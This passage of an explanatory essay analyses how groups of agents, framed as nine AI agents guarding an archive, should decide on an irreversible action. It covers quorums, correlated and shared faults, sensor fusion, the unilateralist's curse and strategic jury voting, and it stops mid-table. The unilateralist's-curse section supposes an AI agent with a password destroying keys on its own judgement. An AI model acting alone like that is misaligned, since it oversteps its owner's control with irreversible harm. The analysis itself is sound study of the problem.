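A group also gains nothing by waiting for information that could not change its decision. Suppose the extra report in the example came from an agent that is right only 60% of the time. The group starts with odds of 19 to 1, and a contrary report from this agent would lower them to 12.7 to 1, still above the 10 to 1 needed for action. The group would act whatever the agent reported, so waiting for the report would only delay the action. Two such agents could change the decision, because two contrary reports would lower the odds to 8.4 to 1. A group that considers each report separately may therefore act too early.

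Irreversibility also stops mattering when delay itself does permanent harm. As d rises to 1, the requirement L/d falls to L, the requirement when the choice is now or never. d can also be a probability. If there is a 60% chance that an intruder will copy everything and leave before the guard arrives, then d is 0.6, and in the two-period example the group should act at once. d therefore accounts for Sunstein's point that failing to act can also be irreversible.

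The owner may be able to change d. If the agents can disconnect the archive from the network while the guard checks, an intruder can take little in the meantime, so delay does almost no harm. A reversible precaution like this, which does little harm itself, makes waiting a better choice and raises the amount of evidence needed to justify destroying the keys.

### Stopping when the first k members have decided

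In the cases so far, one decision-maker receives every report and keeps a running total. Often, though, each observer gathers its own evidence, decides in its own time, and announces only its verdict. The group then adopts the first verdict to gain k supporters.

Raising k always lengthens the average wait. If k is more than half the group, raising it also makes both right and wrong decisions less likely, and the group may never decide at all. For example, nine agents that split seven to two will never produce eight matching verdicts.

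Setting k at 1 makes the group as fast as possible. As the group grows, its decision time falls to the earliest moment at which any member could decide, and its accuracy depends only on which verdict is more likely at that moment. The group can then be very inaccurate if one verdict requires less evidence than the other. Suppose every archive agent takes its own independent readings, each as informative as one of the earlier reports, and needs a lead of four to decide "act" but only two to decide "do not act". No agent can decide "act" before its fourth reading, but during a break-in each agent has a 1% chance of being misled by its first two readings into deciding "do not act". One agent alone misses 1.2% of break-ins. A group of nine that adopts the first verdict misses about 9%, and a group of 500 misses more than 99%.

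Under majority rule, Condorcet's jury theorem applies instead, and the error falls exponentially as the group grows. The group's decision time settles near that of a typical member, because about half the members must decide before the group can.

Majority rule can be faster than adopting the first verdict at the same accuracy, because members of a first-verdict group must each be more careful, which takes time. In numerical calculations for one kind of noisy measurement, the first-verdict rule is faster only in groups of up to about nine if the group may be wrong 10% of the time. At 5%, the limit is about five members, and at 2% majority rule is faster for every group size tried. This favours waiting for several verdicts before an irreversible action, where the permitted error is far smaller.

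### Early deciders

These results assume the members' evidence is independent. If some of it is shared, the first members to decide are less accurate than the rest, even when all members are equally able and require equally strong evidence. In *Correlated Information Reduces Accuracy of Pioneering Decision-Makers*, Stickler, Ott and colleagues (2023) model agents that run Wald's test without communicating. At each step, all agents receive the same observation with probability c, and separate ones otherwise. An agent picked at random has the same accuracy whatever c is. But for any c strictly between 0 and 1, the first to decide is less accurate than an agent working alone, and early deciders can be up to 20% less accurate than late ones. The first decider is least accurate when about half of the observations are shared.

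When one agent has decided and all the others are still undecided, their indecision is a sign that the first verdict may be wrong. If a shared observation is misleading, most agents' private observations will point the other way, which delays their decisions, while an agent whose private observations are also misleading will decide quickly. If the shared observation is correct, private observations tend to agree with it, so the other agents are more likely to have decided already.

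Stickler and colleagues derive an exact formula for two agents that each decide once one answer leads by two readings. At the archive's rates, a verdict from one agent working alone has a likelihood ratio of 81. If the two agents share half their readings, the formula gives a ratio of only 59 for the first verdict. The loss grows with group size, because more undecided agents may have evidence that points the other way.

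Stickler and colleagues find that a majority vote of the first fifth of a group to decide is only slightly more accurate than the first decider, and can be less accurate than a single agent working alone. They suggest giving later verdicts more weight. A system that stops at k verdicts should at least use error rates measured on early deciders, because rates for the whole group will make the system look more reliable than it is.

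Stickler and colleagues note that when agents differ in the quality of their information, the best informed tend to decide first, which can make early verdicts better than late ones. If agents instead differ in how much evidence they require, the first to decide will often be the least careful.

### What silence reveals

An agent that has not announced a decision may still give others evidence. *Bayesian evidence accumulation on social networks* (Karamched, Stolarczyk and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that make irreversible choices and can see one another's decisions but not the evidence behind them. If an agent needs more evidence for one choice than for the other, its silence can become more informative over time.

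Suppose an archive agent acts once the readings for acting lead by four, and decides not to act once the readings against lead by two. On a quiet night, it has an 81% chance of deciding not to act after two readings and a 19% chance of still being undecided. During a break-in, the chance of still being undecided is 99%, which is 5.2 times as high. This ratio rises to 7.5 after four readings and 8.5 after six, and it approaches 9, so a long period of indecision is nearly as strong evidence of a break-in as a single alarm reading. If the agent needed equally strong evidence for both verdicts, and its readings were equally reliable in both states, its indecision would not be evidence for either state.

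An observer can use silence in this way only if it knows the other agents' bounds and is sure that those agents are still working. The calculation also requires independent evidence, which Karamched and colleagues assume. When evidence is shared, an agent about to decide first has a reason for doubt, because the others have probably seen some of the same evidence and remain unconvinced.

Karamched and colleagues find that in larger groups where everyone can see everyone else, the first decision can set off a wave of agreement. This could be dangerous if that decision is wrong and those who follow it act irreversibly. But agents who remain undecided can count how many others have not joined in, and correct for a wrong first decision. On average, these groups can decide faster and more accurately than agents working alone.

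### Gathering evidence alone and in groups

When members share all their evidence as well as their goals, theory predicts that the voting rule shouldn't affect how long they collect evidence. Reshidi and colleagues tested this prediction in a laboratory. Participants watched a noisy line that tended to drift up or down, and had to guess which way. A correct guess earned $2, and each minute of watching cost 40 cents. The screen showed the current probability of each answer, so nobody had to apply Bayes' rule.

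People deciding alone should have stopped when one answer became 81% probable. They stopped at 77% on average, and accepted weaker evidence the longer they had watched. Others had to choose their viewing time in advance, and chose 42 seconds on average when 30 would have been best. People did better when they could stop at any time, counting both the accuracy of their guesses and the cost of watching.

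In groups, all members watched the same line and shared the costs and rewards. When the group needed a unanimous guess, members behaved almost exactly as they would have alone, and the group waited for the member who wanted the most evidence. When two matching guesses were enough, members guessed sooner and were less accurate. Reshidi and colleagues suggest that people want a say in the decision and hurry to vote before others settle it. Another possible reason is that members who expect the others to settle for less evidence over time do better by guessing sooner.

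Groups that could stop at any time and needed unanimity had the best results overall. Under majority rule, fixing the viewing time in advance produced more accurate guesses than letting the group stop when it liked. Reshidi and colleagues conclude that a fixed period may be preferable when a decision affects many people and the cost of collecting evidence is small by comparison. Each kind of wrong guess cost $2 in their experiment, so it doesn't show whether majority groups would be as hasty if one error were 100 times as bad as the other.

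## Theory: faulty sensors and shared errors

The eight-of-nine rule is safe because independent agents almost never raise eight false alarms on the same night. Suppose that all nine agents read the same log, and that on one night in 1,000 a fault fills it with entries that look like an intruder's. Every agent then reports "act", whether or not anyone has broken in. Engineers use the term "common cause" for a fault that can mislead several observers at once. This fault is no more frequent than a break-in, but it makes the eight-of-nine rule about 100 times as harmful as having no agents.

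### The limit on unanimous reports

Let s be the probability of the shared fault, here 0.001, and suppose it is the same whether or not there is an intruder. During a break-in, all n agents report "act" if the fault strikes, or if it doesn't and every agent notices the intruder. On a quiet night they do so if the fault strikes, or if it doesn't and all of them happen to raise a false alarm. The likelihood ratio of a unanimous alarm is therefore

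[s + (1 − s)hⁿ] ÷ [s + (1 − s)fⁿ].

| Agents, all reporting "act" | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio with the shared fault | Chance of a break-in, with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8.9 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 729 | 365 | 27% |
| 4 | 6,561 | 597 | 37% |
| 5 | 59,049 | 585 | 37% |
| 9 | 387 million | 388 | 28% |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 122 | 11% |

With four or more agents, the fault is by far the most likely cause of a unanimous false alarm. Adding another agent doesn't make the fault rarer, but it makes a unanimous alarm less likely during a real break-in, because that agent could miss the intruder. The ratio therefore peaks at four agents and then falls towards 1, the value for a report that carries no information.

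Over 1,000 nights, the owner can expect about one break-in, which all nine agents notice 39% of the time, and about one fault, which always produces nine alarms. That makes about 1.39 unanimous alarms, of which 0.39, or 28%, come from break-ins and the rest from faults.

The top of the formula can't exceed 1 and the bottom can't fall below s, so the ratio can't exceed 1/s, or 1,000, no matter how many agents there are or how good they are. The archive requires a ratio of 99,900. For nine alarms to reach that figure, the fault would have to occur less often than about one night in 258,000, or once in 700 years, which is too rare for any owner to confirm by watching the log.

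Changing the quorum doesn't help, because a unanimous alarm satisfies every k-of-n rule. Under any of these rules, the fault triggers destruction of the keys whenever it occurs, which causes about 100 units of harm per 1,000 nights, compared with 1 unit if the system never acts.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar limit in cryptography. Many systems need large prime numbers and check them with the Rabin–Miller test, which wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time. Repeating the test 64 times should reduce the chance of a wrong pass to one in 2¹²⁸. But a cosmic ray can make the test pass every number by flipping a single bit in the computer's memory. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended error rate. Repeating the test more times on the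 same machine doesn't change this chance, but error-correcting memory reduces it enormously.

### When one dissent strengthens the case

In the archive example, the fault makes every agent report "act", so a single report of "do not act" rules out the fault. Eight alarms and one dissent then have the same likelihood ratio as with independent agents, 9⁷ or about 4.8 million. This is more than 12,000 times the ratio for nine alarms. The owner should therefore destroy the keys if exactly eight agents report an intruder, and leave them alone if all nine do. This odd rule would result in 0.62 units of harm per 1,000 nights, which is better than never acting but much worse than the 0.23 for independent agents, because the owner does nothing about break-ins that all nine agents notice.

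Gunn and colleagues analyse the same effect in police line-ups, using error rates from an experiment on eyewitnesses. A witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. But in 1% of line-ups, something draws attention to the suspect, and each witness picks that person 90% of the time regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, the chance of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses, then declines as more witnesses agree. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

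Gunn and colleagues also apply the model to an ancient Jewish court, the Sanhedrin, which tried most capital cases with 23 judges and acquitted any defendant whom all of them condemned. They assume that a judge votes to convict 75% of guilty defendants and 14% of innocent ones, but that bias in some trials makes each judge vote to convict 95% of the time. If 1% of trials are biased, a defendant condemned by all 23 judges has a 59% chance of being guilty, compared with 79% for one condemned by 22. They warn that the exact figures are unlikely to be right, partly because judges confer. The Talmud instead explains the rule by the court's duty to postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

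One dissent strengthens the case even though the bias does not sway every judge, since each judge in a biased trial still votes to acquit 5% of the time. Let g be the probability that an observer reports "act" during the fault, and h the probability that an observer does so when action is right. Once the fault accounts for most unanimous false alarms, a dissent strengthens the case only if it is more likely when action is right than during the fault, which means g must be greater than h. In the Sanhedrin example, g is 0.95 and h is 0.75.

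The effect disappears at the archive if the fault misleads each agent with probability 0.9 instead of always. Since h is also 0.9, the fault then produces the same pattern of reports as a break-in. Nine alarms and eight alarms both give a ratio of just under 1,000, and neither justifies a shutdown. An owner who still used the exactly-eight rule would suffer about 39 units of harm per 1,000 nights, so the rule is safe only if the owner knows how the fault behaves. If the fault misled each agent with a probability below 0.9, unanimity would again be the strongest evidence.

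Gunn and colleagues mention that the effect can also reverse if observers still give some information about the truth during the fault. Confidence falls as unanimous reports accumulate, but eventually rises again because the group has enough weak reports to reach the right answer even if the fault is present.

A rule that acts on eight alarms but not nine is fragile, so it is usually better to treat unanimity as a reason to inspect the shared source. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates when this is a good use of limited checks. In its model, nine agents each err 20% of the time, except in the 10% of cases with a shared failure. If agents err 80% of the time during a failure, 10% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, and close votes are wrong more often. If they err 90% of the time, 24% of unanimous verdicts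 are wrong, compared with only about 12% of eight-to-one splits.

They then add a verifier that errs 2% of the time and can examine about a quarter of the cases. With the worse failures, checking close votes first leaves a 9.98% error rate, slightly worse than the 9.41% from checking cases at random. Starting with the unanimous votes, where checking has the greatest expected benefit, reduces the error rate to 6.73%. These figures apply only if the verifier doesn't share the failure. If the verifier is always wrong during the milder failures, checking every case leaves an 11.8% error rate, slightly worse than the 11.57% with no checks.

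### Errors that agents partly share

Some shared errors come from milder influences than a corrupted log. For example, agents may have learned from similar data, or a night's records may be unusually confusing for all of them. Li and Hai represent such influences with a one-factor model, in which every agent has a score

Zᵢ = √ρ W + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ

and reports "act" if its score is at most Φ⁻¹(p). The factor W is the same for all agents, while εᵢ belongs to agent i alone. Both follow the standard bell curve, Φ is that curve's cumulative probability, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The probability p equals h when action is right and f when it is wrong. The latent correlation, ρ, sets how much of the score comes from the common factor. At 0 the agents are independent, and as ρ approaches 1 they all make the same decision.

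The model shows why a larger group can stop improving. Suppose action is right and p is above one half. Once W has taken some value w, the only remaining differences between agents are independent, and each agent reports "act" with probability

Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ w)/√(1 − ρ)).

In a very large group, the share of agents reporting "act" settles at this probability. A majority fails if the share is below one half, which happens when the expression inside Φ is negative, or when w is greater than Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ. The chance of drawing such a value of W is

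Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ).

This is the error rate of a majority vote with infinitely many observers. Replacing p with 1 − f in the same formula gives the rate of wrongful action.

For agents that are right 80% of the time, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.842. Li and Hai measured an average latent correlation ρ of roughly 0.6 between language models from different families. Dividing 0.842 by √0.6 gives 1.087, which means the error stops falling at about 13.9%, however many agents are added. A single agent errs 20% of the time, so adding agents removes less than a third of the errors. If ρ is 0.1, the limit is 0.4%.

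Changing the quorum can reduce one kind of error by increasing the other, but it can't remove both. Li and Hai prove that if errors are correlated in both states, every rule that uses only the votes has a minimum expected loss above zero. At the archive's rates and a latent correlation of 0.6, even an infinite group would need 99.999% of its members to report "act" before destroying the keys, a threshold it would reach in only 3.4% of break-ins.

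### How correlation changes the quorum

In finite groups, correlation changes the best value of k because agreement among correlated observers is weaker evidence. The table shows results from the one-factor model for nine archive agents, assuming the same correlation in both states.

| Latent correlation | Likelihood ratio of eight alarms and one dissent | Likelihood ratio of nine alarms | Quorum |
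|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 million | 387 million | 8 |
| 0.1 | 21,000 | 470,000 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 1,500 | 21,000 | none suffices |

A correlation of 0.1 raises the quorum from eight alarms to nine, and at 0.2 even nine alarms can't justify a shutdown. When action is urgent and nearly harmless, so that R is far below 1, correlation lowers the quorum instead. If R were 1/99,900, the best quorum would fall from two of the nine alarms to just one, because silence from most of the group would no longer be strong evidence against acting.

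If the correlation is equal in both states, Li and Hai prove that each additional alarm in a group of fixed size strengthens the case for action. The best quorum is then the smallest number of alarms whose likelihood ratio reaches R, as with independent agents. This result can fail if errors are more strongly correlated when action is wrong. At the archive, false alarms might come mostly from oddities in the shared log, while missed intruders come from individual agents' lapses. Unanimous false alarms would then be more common than unanimous misses.

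For a very large group, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a quadratic function of Φ⁻¹(x), where x is the share of agents reporting "act". The coefficient of the squared term is

½[(1 − ρ_wrong)/ρ_wrong − (1 − ρ_right)/ρ_right],

where ρ_wrong and ρ_right are the latent correlations when action is wrong and when it is right. Equal correlations make this term zero, and the evidence grows steadily with x. If ρ_wrong is larger, the coefficient is negative, so the evidence rises to a peak and then weakens as the vote nears unanimity. Li and Hai give an example with nine agents, h = 0.75 and f = 0.25, in which nine alarms are weaker evidence than eight.

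If ρ_right were instead the larger correlation in that example, nine reports of "do not act" would be weaker evidence against acting than eight such reports and one alarm.

When the correlations differ, Li and Hai recommend calculating the expected loss for every possible k, because stopping at the first count that reaches R may give the wrong answer. This finds the best k-of-n rule, but every such rule acts when the vote is unanimous. An owner who wants to exclude suspicious unanimous votes also needs an upper limit on the number of alarms. Gunn and colleagues recommend such a limit for systems with hidden failures.

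### Counting the faults that could authorize an action

Estimating ρ requires many past cases with known answers, and an archive with one break-in every 2.7 years will have few of them. Its owner can more easily find out which agents use which data. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) uses this information to calculate a "structural epistemic cut". The calculation starts with a list of possible root faults, such as a corrupted database or a broken tool, and the voters each could reach. The cut is the smallest number of root faults that could together reach enough voters to authorize the action.

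In their example, three approvals out of five authorize a change to a computer system, and three of the five reviewers depend on the same automatic measurements. If those measurements are out of date, all three may approve a harmful change. One fault can therefore produce enough votes to authorize the change, so the cut is 1, even though the rule appears to require three separate mistakes. Three reviewers with entirely separate sources would have a cut of 3 under a unanimous rule.

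Adding reviewers while k stays at three can't raise the cut, and it can lower it. If five more reviewers join, each with a separate source, the stale measurements still reach the original three, whose approvals are still enough to authorize the change. If the group of three with separate sources gains three members who all read one database, a single fault in that database becomes enough to produce the three approvals needed.

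Requiring four approvals would raise the cut for the group of five to 2, because the stale measurements reach only three reviewers and a second fault would have to mislead a fourth. Giving one of those three reviewers a separate source would also raise it to 2. He and Yu give bounds for the general case. If no single fault reaches more than m voters, the cut of a k-of-n rule is at least k/m, rounded up, and at most k.

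The cut depends on which faults are on the list. If two reviewers must both approve and they use different online services, the cut appears to be 2, but it falls to 1 if both services query the same database and that database is added to the list. Using different AI models doesn't remove this weakness, since one fault can mislead three models that read the same corrupted data. Three copies of one model with separate data can have a cut of 2 under a two-of-three rule, but only if the list leaves out faults in the model itself.

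He and Yu prove that the cut is a lower limit on how many faults it takes to authorize an unsafe action. The proof assumes that approving an unsafe action is always a mistake, that every such mistake traces back to a listed fault, and that the map includes every voter each fault can reach. A missing connection could therefore make the system look safer than it is. The cut can also understate safety, because a reviewer who receives stale data may notice the date and reject it.

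The count also leaves out how likely each fault is. A cut of 1 might be acceptable if the one fault almost never occurs, while a cut of 3 offers little protection if all three faults are common, so the archive's owner needs the probabilities as well as the map. Suppose the owner gives three of the nine agents separate sources, so that the log fault misleads only the other six. All nine can then raise a false alarm in two ways: either all nine err independently, or the log fault occurs and the remaining three each err. The second is far more likely, with a probability of 0.001 × 0.1³, or one in a million. A unanimous alarm then has a likelihood ratio of about 387,000, which is enough to justify a shutdown, whereas the ratio with only two agents on separate sources would be about 39,000, which is too low.

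This calculation assumes that the three separate sources share no common cause. He and Yu also propose a controller that reconstructs the map from records of the data each agent used and blocks any action whose cut is too small. They have tested it with calculations and simulations, and published 120 tasks for testing it with actual models.

### What discussion does to a vote

Agents with separate sources can still lose their independence by talking before they vote. Suppose five agents are each wrong 30% of the time, and the group acts only if all five agree. If they vote independently, they are unanimously wrong in 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of cases. If each agent first sees the others' votes and adopts the majority view, they are unanimously wrong whenever at least three of them were wrong at first, which happens in 16.3% of cases.

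The discussion also makes each agent more accurate, cutting its error rate from 30% to 16.3%. The harm comes from still treating their agreement as five separate judgements. Without discussion, a unanimous vote to act is 69 times as probable when action is right as when it is wrong. After discussion, it is only about five times as probable, because the unanimity rule has in effect become a majority rule. If the nine archive agents averaged their votes in this way, the eight-of-nine rule would destroy the keys whenever at least five agents had initially raised the alarm, making it equivalent to the majority rule, which does 89 times as much harm as having no agents.

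He and Yu (2026), in *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, model more gradual discussions, in which each agent moves part of the way towards the group's average in every round. They measure the remaining independence by the effective sample size,

N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ̄],

where N is the number of agents and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. If five independent agents each move halfway to the average, the effective sample size is 2 after one round and 1.25 after two. Surveying all five then reduces error hardly more than asking one. In this model agents exchange numerical scores, and if those scores follow a bell curve, complete averaging leaves the five agents unanimously wrong in about 12% of cases. This is lower than 16.3% because scores preserve more information than yes-or-no votes, but it is still about 50 times the figure for independent votes.

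*Keep Ballots Secret* (Rhim and Goyal, 2012) considers agents that use Bayes' rule, which is a less crude way to use other people's opinions than averaging. The agents share a goal and vote one after another, and each has its own independent evidence and can see all earlier votes. Rhim and Goyal find that the best possible team decides exactly as it would with secret ballots, whatever the value of k.

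Showing agents earlier votes has two effects that cancel out. Under the eight-of-nine rule, an early alarm gives later agents more reason to believe there is an intruder, but it also means the remaining eight agents need only seven more alarms, so each should be more cautious about adding one. The effects cancel because an agent's vote changes the outcome only if exactly seven of the other eight raise the alarm. A careful agent already votes as if that were so, and learning that one of those seven has voted tells it nothing new. An agent that notices only the first effect will copy earlier votes too readily, so showing votes can do harm and has no benefit.

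Rhim and Goyal assume that all agents have evidence of equal quality and that the first agent votes the same way whether or not others can see its vote. Their result also applies only when a fixed quorum of votes decides the outcome. A group whose members shared their evidence could do better.

*Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) compares sharing evidence with sharing decisions. In its model, agents receive new private evidence in every period and choose the action that currently looks best. One set of simulations keeps the total amount of evidence the same for every group size. In groups of 40 and of 100, each agent is wrong about 14% of the time in the tenth period if agents see only one another's choices. The error rate falls to 0.07% if they see one another's evidence.

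The difference arises because an early consensus outweighs each agent's private evidence. Once the agents have settled on the same action, each has good reason to keep choosing it even when its own new evidence points the other way, so the others learn little about that evidence from its choices. A wrong consensus can last a long time while every agent privately holds evidence against it. For evidence that follows a bell curve, Harel and colleagues prove that in the long run any number of agents watching one another's choices learn more slowly than four agents sharing their evidence.

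The problem depends on information flowing in both directions. In another version, one agent sees everybody's choices while the others see only their own evidence. That agent learns at a speed proportional to the size of the group. A system with an irreversible action could do the same by having agents report to one collector without seeing one another's reports. It could instead pool the evidence and make one decision from it, in which case nobody should count the agents' agreement as additional support.

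### Conflicting measurements

Some sensors report a quantity instead of "act" or "do not act". One wildly wrong reading can throw off a simple average. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) addresses this problem with sensors that report a range of values. A working sensor's range always contains the true value, but a faulty sensor's range may not.

If at most m of n sensors are faulty, the true value must lie in at least n − m of the ranges the sensors report. Marzullo's method finds every such value and returns the smallest interval containing them all. *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) gives a computer-checked proof that this interval always contains the true value.

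Suppose four meters measure how much data left the archive in the past hour. The owner knows that normal backups never exceed 17.5 gigabytes and assumes that at most one meter is faulty.

| Meter | Range, in gigabytes |
|---|---|
| A | 18 to 22 |
| B | 17 to 20 |
| C | 15 to 19 |
| D | 13 to 16.9 |

The true value must lie in at least three ranges. A, B and C overlap between 18 and 19, and no other value is in three ranges, so the result is 18 to 19 gigabytes. This is above the limit for a normal backup. Meter D must be the faulty one, because its range doesn't overlap with A's or B's.

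The method can be very sensitive to small changes. If meter D had reported 13 to 17, B, C and D would all have included the value 17. A might then be the faulty meter and the true value exactly 17, so the result would widen to 17 to 19. A change of 0.1 in D's reading would move the lower end by a gigabyte, and the owner could no longer be sure that the amount was above 17.5.

Schmid and Schossmaier proposed a steadier method, and *Towards a theory of granular sets* (2014) gives the steps. With one possible fault, the range runs from the second-highest lower end to the second-lowest upper end. The lower ends are 18, 17, 15 and 13, and the upper ends are 16.9, 19, 20 and 22, so the result is 17 to 19. It stays the same if D's upper end changes from 16.9 to 17. Rushby generally prefers this method because small changes in the readings produce only small changes in the result. The wider range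 is also more cautious for an irreversible action, since it would stop the owner from acting on a difference of 0.1 gigabytes.

Both guarantees depend on the limit on faulty sensors. *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) compares several methods in simulations with ten sensors, one to seven of them faulty. It reports that Marzullo's method performs well when no more than a third are faulty. A group of agents using the method must also agree on the readings, which is harder if a faulty sensor sends different values to different agents.

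A shared cause can push the number of faulty meters past the limit. If meters A and B share a power supply that makes both read too high, the true value could be between 15 and 16.9 gigabytes, where C and D agree, and the traffic could be an ordinary backup. Setting Marzullo's method to allow for two faulty meters widens the result to 15 to 20 gigabytes, which is too wide to show whether anything is wrong.

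## Theory: acting alone, voting and agreeing over unreliable messages

In the rules so far, a collector counts the reports, and action follows only if there are enough of them. Suppose instead that each of the nine archive agents can destroy the keys alone, and does so whenever its own reading suggests an intruder. This makes the quorum one in practice, so false alarms would destroy the keys on 61% of quiet nights. Over 1,000 nights, this would cause about 61,000 units of harm, compared with 1 unit for never acting.

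These agents are careless, because the chance of a break-in is still below 1% after a single alarm. But a group whose members can each act alone also goes wrong when every member judges sensibly.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine 20 countries that all want what is best for everyone, each able to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide the risks are too great, but one disagrees and releases the particles, which cools the planet. The action goes ahead because of the most favourable of the 20 estimates, which is often too favourable.

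In their model, each of N agents estimates the value V of an initiative and acts if the estimate is positive. The errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one agent goes ahead with a harmful initiative is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one agent acts is then 16% with one agent, 50% with four and 97% with 20. A good initiative fails only if all N agents are too pessimistic, so the group undertakes too many initiatives. Condorcet's theorem concerns the typical judgement, which becomes more reliable as the group grows, but here the highest estimate decides, and it becomes less reliable.

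Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so earlier. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of land. The unilateralist's curse also applies to reversible actions, but less severely, because somebody can undo the mistake with some effort.

The first remedy they consider is sharing the evidence. This isn't always possible, because people may not know who else could act, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous, as with instructions for making a weapon.

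An agent that can't reach the others can still allow for them. Bidders at an auction face a similar problem, since the winner is usually the person who most overestimated what the item is worth, and sensible bidders therefore offer less. Likewise, an agent should ask what the initiative would be worth if every other agent had decided against it, because only then does its own decision matter. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier draft, give the formula. Each agent should act only if its estimate exceeds the cutoff T that maximises

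∫ V P(V) [1 − (1 − F(V − T))ᴺ] dV,

where P(V) is the prior probability density of V, and the square bracket is the chance that at least one estimate exceeds T. If V and the errors both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best cutoff is 0 for one agent, 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

The other remedy is for each person to leave the decision to the group or to one of its members, whatever they privately believe. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". People can follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think such a vote would pass. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards action.

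The table applies the model to five agents, with one initiative that does harm (V = −1) and another that does as much good (V = 1).

| Who decides | Harmful initiative goes ahead | Good initiative goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent, on its own estimate | 58% | 99.99% |
| Each agent, with the best cutoff (about 1.13) | 8% | 95% |
| One agent chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
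| The average of all five estimates | 1% | 99% |

A more cautious cutoff prevents most of the damage without any communication, but a simple vote works better.

Caution helps less when agents receive only a yes-or-no signal. The 2013 draft describes agents that each see a red or green light, which is right 75% of the time, and recommends ignoring some green lights at random. Suppose there are nine agents, and good and bad initiatives are equally common and have equal stakes. If every agent acts on a green light, a bad initiative goes ahead 92% of the time. The best rule they can share is to act on only 24% of green lights, which reduces this to 43%, while good initiatives still go ahead 83% of the time. One agent deciding alone would do better than nine following this rule, because bad initiatives would go ahead only 25% of the time and good ones 75%.

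### Has acting alone done more good than harm?

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) accepts the theory but argues that institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch those effects. Entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think worthless are usually wrong, but society benefits from their trying. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, where society has few safeguards. Irreversible actions also lack protection, because no later stage can catch the mistake.

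A stronger objection is that history seems to favour people who acted alone. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't. In their 2013 draft, they add that a rule against acting alone might have required Galileo to obey the Church, an implication they call embarrassing. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, adds Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. It argues that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already discourage people from acting alone, so adding such a rule would mostly slow progress.

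Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also say the curse may have done some good by offsetting too much deference to authority. If so, removing the curse without reducing the deference could make things worse. The answer therefore depends on how strongly a group already discourages its members from acting alone. Ellsberg risked prison, but an AI agent with a password faces no such deterrent unless its owner creates one.

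The historical cases are also a poor test of the model, which assumes that everybody wants the same thing. A reader of the essay pointed out in a comment that many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. And some of the celebrated initiatives were easy to reverse. Semmelweis had doctors wash their hands, and they could have stopped if it had harmed patients.

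### When any member can block the action

The curse also works in reverse when any one agent can block an action. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto most resolutions, so the most pessimistic member decides. If the five agents in the table each had a veto, a harmful initiative would almost never go ahead, but a good one would go ahead only 42% of the time. The archive has the same problem if its password is split into nine fragments that are all needed.

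Bostrom and colleagues recommend the same kind of correction for vetoes. A member with a veto should ask what the initiative would be worth if everyone else approved of it, because the veto has no effect otherwise. This is the central idea in the theory of strategic voting.

### Voting as if the vote were decisive

Under a unanimity rule, a vote against action matters only if all the others have voted to act. A voter whose own reading points against action should therefore consider those other votes, which may easily outweigh one reading. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) that voting honestly, according to one's own reading, can thus be irrational even when all voters share a goal.

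Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer applied this reasoning to juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). In their model, each juror has a private reading of the evidence and wants to convict only if guilt is probable enough. Suppose there are 12 jurors whose readings are right 80% of the time, guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and jurors want odds of guilt of at least 9 to 1 before convicting. Suppose also that one juror's reading points to innocence, while the other 11 vote according to their own readings and all vote to convict. Their votes multiply the odds of guilt by 4¹¹, and the one juror's reading divides them by 4. The odds are then about a million to one, so that juror should vote to convict.

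But if every juror reasoned this way, the jury would convict everyone, and the other 11 votes would no longer be evidence of guilt. The equilibrium, in which no juror can do better by changing strategy alone, lies in between. A juror who reads "innocent" votes to convict with probability x. Each juror then votes to convict a guilty defendant with probability 0.8 + 0.2x and an innocent one with probability 0.2 + 0.8x. The juror is willing to vote either way only if the odds, given 11 votes to convict and one reading of innocence, are exactly 9 to 1:

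[(0.8 + 0.2x)/(0.2 + 0.8x)]¹¹ × ¼ = 9.

The solution is x = 0.58, so jurors ignore more than half of their readings of innocence.

| Votes needed to convict | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants convicted |
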